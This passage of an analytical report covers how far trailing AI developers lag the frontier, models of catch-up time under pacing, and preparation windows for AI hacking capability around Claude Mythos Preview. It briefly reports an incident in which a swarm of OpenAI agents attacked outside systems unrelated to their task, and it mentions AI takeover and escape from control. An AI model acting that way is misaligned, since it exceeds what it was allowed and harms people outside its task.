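Benchmark results can also differ from what people prefer in regular use. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis tests, but SemiAnalysis staff preferred Fable 5 for their own work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it.

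### Improvement where developers lag

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied catching up within particular skills. They used Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. For each new release, they compared the developer's improvement in a category with its earlier gap to the best rival:

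improvement = developer's usual gain in the category + category's average gain that quarter + 0.48 × gap + remainder

A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. At that rate, a developer 60 points behind in mathematics and 20 behind in creative writing would be expected to improve about 19 points more in mathematics, other things being equal. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study, and was strongest among weaker models.

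Some of the improvement could be chance. A developer with an unluckily low rating will look further behind than it is and will probably do better next time. Raman and colleagues checked for this and concluded that chance alone didn't explain the result. They don't claim that competition on leaderboards caused the improvement.

Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53 percent, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth fell by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the top rose 2.4-fold, so the gaps didn't narrow only because leading developers released more models.

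These results are good evidence that the gap between leading and trailing developers is narrowing in user preference. They are weaker evidence about the most demanding abilities, since a voter with an ordinary request may be unable to tell a very good model from a slightly better one. K3 did very well on Arena in the same month that it failed to take full control in any of the 41 browser tests.

### Growing, stable or shrinking

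Comparing a figure from one organisation with a later one from another mostly shows differences in method. Repeated measurements by the same group are more useful.

| Source and measure | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open-weight models on the ECI | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| AISI, open-weight models at hacking | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (July 2026) |
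| Raschka, selected open-weight models at release | 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) | 95 days (Kimi K3), 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

The lag grew slightly on the first measure, shrank on the second and shows no clear trend on the third. AISI's December results suggest the hacking lag has stayed about the same since July. Overall, the lag in months looks roughly stable, though it may have narrowed somewhat in hacking. The best open-weight models are probably about three to seven months behind the best public closed ones, depending on the field.

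Forecasts of a full catch-up depend heavily on which index is used. In scaling01's trend lines for the Intelligence Index, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027, while the ECI lines never cross. Of the two, only the Intelligence Index has a maximum score, which makes models' scores converge near the top.

The capability gap can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. If frontier progress speeds up from 8 points a year to 16 and the lag stays at six months, the gap doubles from 4 points to 8. Epoch AI's finding that frontier progress has accelerated therefore makes a growing capability gap more likely, even though the lag has changed little.

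The size of any such growth may depend mostly on one company. In July, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year, or 18 without the uncertain score for Mythos Preview. OpenAI was gaining 14.3, about the same as Moonshot's 13.8 and less than Z.ai's 16.2. On the Intelligence Index, Google was already behind the best Chinese models.

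## How long a lead lasts when the leader slows down

The lags in the previous section come from periods when leaders and followers were both advancing. Many people in the AI industry now want the leaders to slow down, and a lag of three to seven months doesn't show how long a leader could go slower before a follower overtook it. The relevant figure is the *catch-up time*, the time a follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped advancing.

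### The case for spending a lead

A leader that is far enough ahead could stop building stronger models for a while, use its staff and computers for safety work, and resume before anyone overtook it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a milder version, *pacing*, in which developers keep advancing but more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone in ways worth studying. Today's models can do both, so researchers can learn much more from them. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

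Amodei wrote in September 2026 because AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. He warned that a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

One objection to the leader slowing down is that followers would keep going. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks that halting and later resuming from a worse position would be a blunder, but is more open to pacing, while noting that nobody has settled what pacing would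 mean in practice.

Others think the lead is too short to help much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting and policy group where Lifland works, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. If the talks failed, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. How slowly they could go depends on what drives Chinese developers' progress.

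### What the calendar lag leaves out

If a leader six months ahead stopped, a follower that kept advancing at its old speed would catch up in about six months. But tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* that part of that speed comes from the leader. They would rather ask what the gap between the United States and China would be if the United States slowed down.

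They divide the capabilities of Chinese models into homegrown and American-derived. The homegrown ones come from China's own computing power, talent and data. The American-derived ones come from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, staff returning from American companies, and the use of American models in research. They consider distillation the most important of these sources to address, because it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to restrict.

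*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to distill and less advanced methods to steal.

Distillation and copied methods should become less useful as a follower closes the gap, because they bring it closer to what the leader already has. Other items on the list, such as smuggled chips and American models that help write code, are just as useful to a follower that has caught up. This difference is important for predicting catch-up time.

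### A model of catching up

The economist Li Gan built this distinction into a mathematical model. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a follower advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, the flow of knowledge from the leader:

follower's speed = *a* + δ × *G*

Here *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, *G* is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide and slows as the gap narrows.

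If the leader stops, the gap shrinks at exactly this speed. The quantity *G* + *a*/δ then falls by a constant proportion each month, so after *t* months

*G*(*t*) + *a*/δ = (*G* + *a*/δ) × e^(−δ*t*)

where *G* on the right is the gap when the leader stopped. Setting *G*(*t*) to zero and solving for *t* gives

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + *u*), where *u* = δ*G*/*a*

*u* is the ratio of diffusion's contribution to that of the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If *u* is 4, diffusion contributes four times as much as research.

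The calendar lag comes from the same quantities. A follower that was keeping pace before the halt moved at speed *a* + δ*G*, so it was *G* / (*a* + δ*G*) months behind. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives

catch-up time / lag = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

The ratio depends only on *u*. Without diffusion, the ratio is 1, so the calendar lag is the right measure. The more a follower relies on diffusion, the longer it needs.

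Gan takes a lag of 4 to 8 months and a catch-up time of about 12 months from the AI Futures Project. With a 6-month lag, the ratio is 2, which requires a *u* of about 3.9. Diffusion then accounts for 3.9/4.9, or about 80 percent, of the follower's progress. The table gives results for three lags, each with a 12-month catch-up time. The last two columns show the formula's results with δ halved or set to zero once the leader stops.

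| Calendar lag | *u* | Progress from diffusion | Catch-up time, diffusion halved | Catch-up time, no diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 15.8 | 94% | 19 months | 67 months |
| 6 months | 3.9 | 80% | 16 months | 29.5 months |
| 8 months | 1.4 | 58% | 14.5 months | 19 months |

In the 6-month case, the follower closes half the gap in less than four months and needs another eight to close the rest. Near the end it relies almost entirely on its own research, which alone would have taken 29.5 months to close the whole gap.

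Halving diffusion would add only about four months to the lead, because the follower's own research continues. Halving the speed of that research would add about as much. Ending diffusion completely would add far more, but that would mean stopping every flow of knowledge from the leader, and distillation is only one of them.

These figures come from a simple version of the model, in which the speed of the follower's own research is constant. Gan also built a fuller version in which each country's computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research. It runs from the point when AI automates machine learning engineering to the point when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which the leader reaches in 18 months at full speed. In this version, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. The increase is smaller than in the simple version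 because the follower's own research keeps accelerating. Cutting the speed of that research by a quarter instead lengthens the catch-up time to 13.5 months.

### Slowing without stopping

A leader that only slows down may keep its lead indefinitely. If it advances at a steady speed *v*, the gap moves towards

long-run gap = (*v* − *a*) / δ

The follower never overtakes the leader if *v* is at least *a*, the speed of the follower's own research. If *v* is lower, the follower eventually overtakes, unless the leader finishes first.

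In the 6-month example, *a* is about a fifth of the leader's original speed. A leader at half speed would therefore stay ahead, but the gap would shrink to half its original size after a year and eventually settle at about 37 percent of it. The catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about 8 months after a year, and eventually to just under 7. The leader would then have less time if it later needed to stop.

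In the fuller version of the model, the leader keeps its lead if it spends at least 0.86 percent of its compute on capability research, compared with the 50 percent it spends at full speed. If it spends 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The minimum is so low partly because Gan assumes steeply diminishing returns, so that four times the compute only doubles the speed of research. It also depends on how slow the follower's own research is.

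*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reaches a similarly optimistic conclusion from estimates of real computing power. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that the American company therefore does research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models. It could match its rival's research speed with a fraction of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security or customers. Parrack considers the compute advantage more durable than a few months' lead in research, which China could erase overnight by stealing a model's weights.

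A leader that slows down may also lose less time than it seems. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks.

### When both sides pause

An agreement between the United States and China could in principle provide more time than the American lead does. If both countries stopped advancing, the capability gap would stay the same. But both would probably keep adding chips, so the longer the pause lasted, the faster a follower that secretly resumed research would catch up.

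In Gan's fuller version, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of a mutual pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors who needed ten months to discover a violation would discover one at the start of the pause before the follower caught up, but a year into the pause they would discover it more than a month after the follower had caught up.

Gan then asks how long both countries would want to keep such an agreement. Each pays for monitoring, and each can resume development if it discovers a violation in time. As the catch-up time falls, the countries need more frequent checks to discourage cheating, and eventually the checks cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. With Gan's example values, that happens almost 19 months into the pause, when the catch-up time has dropped to 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement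 would remain worthwhile until about month 32, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would never be worthwhile. Gan chose these values for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. More generally, a long pause, such as the five-year one proposed by the AI Futures Project, needs stricter monitoring over time or limits on new chips.

The problem is worse between close rivals. If a follower is six months behind when the pause starts, has as much compute as the leader, and gets no help from diffusion, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, because it now has more compute than the leader had when making the same progress.

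A leader that falls behind during a pause can still reach the final milestone first. In one scenario in Gan's model, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower keeps going. The follower draws level after 12 months and then slows down, because it has nobody left to copy. The leader resumes with three years of accumulated chips and reaches the final milestone first, less than four months after resuming. Whether a temporary loss of the lead is a disaster depends on what a country could do while it is ahead.

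### How reliable the 12 months are

The 80 percent figure for diffusion is an estimate that Gan derived from the AI Futures Project's judgments about the lag and the catch-up time, so it is only as good as those judgments. For a 6-month lag, the same formula would put diffusion at 58 percent of the follower's progress if the catch-up time were 9 months instead of 12, and at about 27 percent if it were 7 months. The evidence on distillation doesn't narrow this range much, since researchers still disagree about how much followers gain from distillation.

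The estimate of 12 months is also hard to reconcile with how much compute followers have. In Gan's fuller version, the follower's own research is only 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be with equally capable models, a speed that a developer with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute could reach. Parrack's figures imply about 53 percent for a leading Chinese company. Gan also calculated catch-up times for followers with faster research and less diffusion, again starting six months behind. These followers take 7.6 months at 42 percent of the leader's research speed and 6 months at 71 percent, so Parrack's figures suggest about 7 months. A Chinese company may get less out of its compute than an American one, for instance because its researchers have less experience with very large training runs, but the difference would have to be enormous to justify 13 percent.

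The assumption that diffusion fades may also be wrong. If the leader stops but keeps selling access to its best model, the follower can keep collecting answers throughout the pause. A student model can also surpass its teacher, so the follower may still be learning a lot from the leader's answers when it catches up. If diffusion continued at its initial rate until then, catching up would take six months, the same as the calendar lag. But a follower probably copies the easiest things first and has to work out the hardest ones by itself, which favors Gan's assumption. Diffusion may well fade more slowly in fields where good answers are easy to collect and check.

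The model doesn't account for theft. A follower that stole the leader's weights would close the gap at once, whatever the values of *a* and δ.

Most of these corrections shorten the catch-up time, so for a 6-month lag, 12 months looks more like a high estimate than a central one. The catch-up time is also proportional to the lag. At a ratio of 2, the 93-day lag that Raschka measured for the best open-weight model in early December would give a catch-up time of about six months. Even 12 months would be at the bottom of the range of one to two years that Amodei thinks would make a large difference, and far short of the many years Lifland wants.

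### Whether the time would reduce the risk

Gan also estimates how a pause would change the probability of a catastrophe, such as losing control of AI. The estimate starts from another AI Futures Project judgment, that a leader developing at full speed has a 75 percent chance of causing one. With a follower racing too, the total probability rises to 80 percent. If the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute into safety, the total falls to 29 percent, because what it learns makes all its later models safer.

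This large reduction depends on the assumption in Gan's main case that the first country to complete the process ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI for defence. If the follower's development remains dangerous, the 12-month pause reduces the probability only from 99 to 94 percent. Sharing the results of safety research then matters more than the pause alone, and the probability would fall to 47 percent if the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress.

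The timing of a slowdown also matters. Gan tested a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. This rule makes the leader itself safer but raises the probability of a catastrophe in either country from 80 to 97 percent. It slows the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to develop models almost as dangerous. The probability is 41 percent if the leader instead spreads the delay over the whole period, devoting 5 percent of its compute to capability research and 25 percent to safety throughout.

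These percentages are too speculative to use as forecasts, but the reasoning behind them shows a weakness in the argument that a leader should use its lead to slow down and work on safety. That work protects the world only if followers adopt it or the leader can defend against the followers' models.

### The proposals of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model on its own by at least six weeks, to January, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve future models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents such steps as a start towards legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded outside evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development. The proposed legal waiting period is 60 to 90 days.

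The training delay probably has little direct effect, because it postpones only one model while research at other companies continues. Lifland considers Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks it doesn't go far enough.

A waiting period could do more because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, where a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are modest because researchers keep using the best existing model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. That is true of it as a way to gain time, though Amodei describes it as an experiment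 and a small first step.

Limiting research compute would have a larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies spend no more than 15 percent of their compute on capability research and shift the rest to customers and safety. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the *intelligence explosion*, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI research on AI, by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent disaster, and that governments should therefore use it to set up something more lasting.

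Whether the United States could keep its lead under such a cap depends on how good the follower's own research is. The example company in the proposal starts with 64 percent of its compute in capability research. With the returns Gan assumes, cutting this to 15 percent would reduce its research speed to about half, still far above the minimum in Gan's model. Parrack's figures leave almost no margin. A Chinese company that has 1/3.5 of an American rival's compute and uses half of it for capability research devotes the equivalent of 14 percent of the rival's total compute to that research. The cap would leave the two doing about the same amount of research, and the existing gap would gradually close through diffusion.

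A cap also needs verification. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that a rule delaying the internal use of new models needs such audits too, because a company could otherwise break it on computers that nobody monitors.

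American companies also compete with each other. OpenAI's best models are close to Anthropic's, so a company that stopped alone could lose its place within weeks or months, whatever happened in China. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that complete the dangerous period in 18 months when they compete, and in 69 months when a common rule sets their research spending to maximize their combined interests. If only one company slows to the rule's pace, the others slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than if all three followed the rule. In September 2026, six companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race.

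## The time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its spread

Even if a leading developer doesn't slow down, its lead gives other people some time to prepare. When its model first becomes able to do something dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, criminals and terrorist groups usually can't get an equally capable model straight away. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this delay the *critical period* in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls it an *adaptation buffer* in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

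### The argument for a preparation window

The case for relying on this interval has four premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities appear first in the models of a few large developers.
2. Those developers notice the capabilities and warn others.
3. Reproducing a capability gets cheaper at a roughly known rate, so governments can estimate when it will spread.
4. People can build useful defences before then.

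Most dangerous capabilities probably appear first at large developers, because they depend on general ability, which takes a lot of compute. Some biological capabilities may be exceptions. An early version of the protein model AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. One chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second could do that in 28 hours. If a specialised model of that size could help someone design a dangerous virus, many laboratories could train one immediately, and there would be no delay before the capability spread. Pilz, Heim and Brown acknowledge this exception but expect most dangerous capabilities to come from large general-purpose models. Toner also raises the possibility that someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

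Without rigorous testing, developers will also miss some of their models' capabilities until after a wide release, when malicious users may already have them. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore want governments to require large developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share the results. Toner also values forecasts, because they let defenders start preparing before a capability arrives. One source of forecasts is the *uplift trial*, in which a developer measures how much a model helps people with a task such as making a biological weapon.

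Estimates of how quickly a capability gets cheaper to reproduce range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The rate may also differ between capabilities. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 was weak at hacking because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so training data collected from Claude would contain few examples. A government can partly address this uncertainty by planning for the fastest plausible spread, though that makes preparation more expensive.

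The premise that defences can be ready in time is the hardest to support. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult, especially if several new threats arrive within a few years. But defences can be worthwhile without stopping every attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) groups them by whether they help people avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy the damage. Defenders can take some of these measures without a better AI model than the attacker's. For instance, DNA synthesis companies can screen orders for dangerous sequences, hospitals can stockpile protective equipment, and governments can plan how to restore services after a large cyberattack.

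Toner offers this approach as an alternative to trying to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. The compute needed for a fixed capability keeps falling, so restrictions would have to cover more people every year. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner still supports limited delays, such as leading developers keeping new models private for a while, because they lengthen the buffer.

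The argument is about people misusing AI, and it is much weaker for models that might escape human control. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that a developer could hardly use such a model for defence. Even if the first developer to build one did not deploy it, falling costs would eventually let a less careful developer build another.

### How long retraining takes

Suppose a capability first needs 10²⁶ FLOP, and a group that wants it can afford only 10²⁴. If the compute needed falls *g*-fold a year, the group has to wait

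waiting time in years = log(10²⁶ / 10²⁴) / log(*g*)

The table gives the result for this group and for two others with ten times as much and a tenth as much compute.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Group with 10²⁵ FLOP | Group with 10²⁴ FLOP | Group with 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

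Cheaper chips shorten the wait further. If the group's budget each year buys 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, the wait in the middle column drops from 4.2 to 3.2 years at the slowest rate, but by only about a month at the fastest rate.

Late warnings matter most when progress is fast. Suppose the first developer takes six months to notice the capability and tell anyone. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, defenders still have 44 of the original 50 months before the group with 10²⁴ FLOP can reach the capability. If it improves 60-fold a year, they have less than 8 of the original 13.5 months.

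### Release and theft as shortcuts

These waits are upper limits for anyone with the skill to train a model, because they could use a published model instead. The wait ends when the group can afford to train its own model, when a developer releases an equally capable open-weight model, or when someone steals or leaks the original, whichever comes first. Open-weight models have recently been about three to seven months behind the best public closed models, much less than the 13.5 months in the example, even though the example assumes the fastest rate of progress.

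Stealing a model's weights may spread the capability less widely than releasing them. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect competitors, states and major terrorist groups to try to steal the weights of leading models. A state that succeeded might keep the weights to itself, but if a thief published them, the effect would be the same as that of an open-weight release.

Once a model's weights are public, the relevant cost is that of running it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long attempt at attacking a simulated company network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which got about as far as Opus 4.5. An attempt with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $1.19 but got less far. Some useful open models are also small. In Lebovic's tests on unpublished security flaws, a Qwen model that can run on a laptop in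 compressed form did better than Claude Opus 4.6 in some scenarios, but it was not a general replacement for Opus.

### How Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview

Hacking ability in 2026 is a good test of the argument because Anthropic tried to give defenders time to prepare. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners besides the company itself that got access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised these users up to $100 million of free use in total and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

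Anthropic's model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and it had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse if it released its own model.

Anthropic therefore did what the second premise requires, but did so six weeks after its employees began using a version of the model. Some partners had also been using it for several weeks before the announcement.

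Access grew in stages. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools, so the first 200 or so organisations were a very small fraction of them. In October it began offering three levels of access to security professionals who pass its checks.

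### What defenders did with the time

Large companies found flaws much faster than before. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress update of 22 May, reports that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October.

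Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 major organisations reported 262 percent more serious flaws in May than their 2025 baseline. Some of this increase came from greater spending on the search, because Glasswing paid for a great deal of searching and earlier models were already good at finding flaws. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's clearest advance was in turning known flaws into working attacks, where it was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Defenders can use this ability to help confirm which suspected flaws are real.

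Fixing the flaws went much more slowly, especially in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, and a fix took two weeks on average, but some maintainers also asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies fixed their own code faster. Customers of an Anthropic security product fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7.

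The open-source backlog then grew. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record in November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. VulnCheck also doubts that the findings are as accurate as Anthropic's 94 percent figure suggests, because curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

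Those numbers understate what Glasswing achieved. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source results, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix flaws in their own products. Anthropic also said in May that it was probably missing some open-source fixes, since maintainers don't always announce them. Even so, 15 recorded fixes in about two months is a poor result for software that much of the internet relies on.

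A fix protects only the people who install it. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that at 1,293 companies, 86 to 97 percent of the unfixed serious flaws were more than 90 days old. Many companies therefore have a long backlog, which a four- or seven-month window may not be enough to clear. These figures don't show that most flaws take this long to fix, because the ones a company fixes quickly soon drop out of the count.

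Software companies are under growing pressure to fix flaws faster. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will publish details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, even if nobody has fixed it (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). In 2028 the limit will fall to 30 days. A shorter deadline pushes companies to act, but it also gives attackers the details of any flaw still unfixed.

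### How soon other models came close

Within a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to matching Mythos Preview. It completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview, and no earlier model had completed it. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. This was partly a misunderstanding, as Epoch AI found that some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and that the version Glasswing partners received was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing attacks. Because GPT-5.5 was a closed model, OpenAI could also still act against misuse.

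Open-weight models took longer, and it is unclear which one reached the threshold first. In July, Kimi K3 was still far behind in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold. Its weights were public by about mid-September, roughly five months after Mythos Preview's launch. But Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking. Counting back from its release, it would be comparable to closed models from March or earlier, before Mythos Preview came out.

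The case is stronger for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November. AISI found that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which according to Epoch AI is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the simulated networks had antivirus software on every machine, and that K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost about $42 each. The model did not refuse any of the tasks.

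K3.1 Pro may still be weaker at writing working attack code, the skill where Mythos Preview stood out most. Moonshot reduced this ability before publishing the weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). However, anyone with the weights and enough compute can try to train it back in.

The window was therefore about seven months for attacks on whole networks, and perhaps longer for the most difficult attack code. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. K3.1 Pro's weights came out five months later, slightly earlier than forecast, but this was only one model from one company. At any of the rates in the table, a group with a hundredth of Anthropic's compute would have had to wait at least a year to train its own model.

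### How much harm followed

The spread of these models hasn't yet caused the disaster some people feared in April. In early autumn Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had been open-weight from the start. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October", along with more reports of hacking. At the end of October Lambert still largely held that view but was nervous about it, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how companies handle software.

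The October figures are hard to interpret. One would expect a surge in disclosed flaws if attackers were gaining ground, but also if defenders were finding and reporting flaws before anyone used them. Attackers are known to have used two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. That is encouraging, but the count leaves out any flaws that attackers found themselves. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Glasswing, so the limited harm so far could mean that the preparation worked or that the original danger was smaller than Anthropic thought.

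### Whether defenders with stronger models stay ahead

Defenders can keep moving to newer models. By the time K3.1 Pro's weights were public, Anthropic was already offering Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted security teams. If open-weight models stay several months behind the frontier, defenders can always search their software with a better model than the public can download.

Finding a flaw first helps only if the fix arrives in time. For a flaw that needs a frontier model to find, a rough measure of the danger is

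time exposed = time until users install the fix − time until attackers' models can find the flaw

counting both from the day the defender finds it. If open-weight models can find the flaw after five months, a user who installs the fix after three is never exposed to them, while one who takes a year is exposed for seven months. A stronger model at the frontier doesn't change this unless it also speeds up the repairs. Flaws that today's open models can already find give defenders no head start at all.

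Large software companies are likely to stay ahead because they can repair their own products and send out updates automatically, but volunteer projects and organisations with old equipment may not. Anthropic expects the long run to favour defenders, because developers will use AI to catch flaws before they release software, and a fix can protect every user who installs it. It considers the present period more dangerous because models are exposing old flaws faster than people can fix them.

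Using AI for more of the defensive work could help, but Pilz, Heim and Brown note that the AI may need special permission. A system that defends a hospital or power grid might need access to sensitive networks and the authority to act without waiting for a person, which creates risks of its own.

### Why biological risks may be different

A few months' lead over attackers' models is worth less in biology than in computing. Defenders can fix software with an update, but a vaccine or drug has to be tested, manufactured and distributed, and a better AI model speeds up only some of those steps. Failure in biology can also do more harm. Defenders can learn from many limited cyberattacks, but a single engineered pandemic could kill millions of people.

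Biological attackers need physical materials and laboratory skill, which hackers mostly don't. Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening DNA orders, which could stop an attacker even after the necessary knowledge has spread. Toner would add disease monitoring and broad treatments, such as a universal flu vaccine, that don't depend on predicting the exact pathogen. These defenses remain useful however good the attacker's model is, but many take years to build.

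The window for biology may also have opened earlier than the one for hacking. Toner thought it had already opened for helping novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. OpenAI was describing Deep Research, a product from early 2025, and the best open-weight models of 2026 score well above that generation on general tests. They may not be as far ahead in biology, but it would be unwise to assume that much of the window is left.

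If a capability gives attackers a lasting advantage over defenders, more preparation time may not be enough. Heim and Pilz argue that governments should watch for such capabilities early and prepare ways to delay their spread, including tighter control over who can use large amounts of compute.

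## Compute thresholds and chip export controls

Some laws already place extra duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set number of operations, and the United States restricts exports of the best AI chips to China. Critics of both policies are mostly right that efficiency gains will defeat rules meant to keep a particular capability from spreading, but mostly wrong that they will defeat rules meant to identify the leading developers or preserve their lead.

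### Thresholds in current law

The European Union's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's current text of *Article 51* presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will use the same figure as California.

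| Law | Training compute | Other test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
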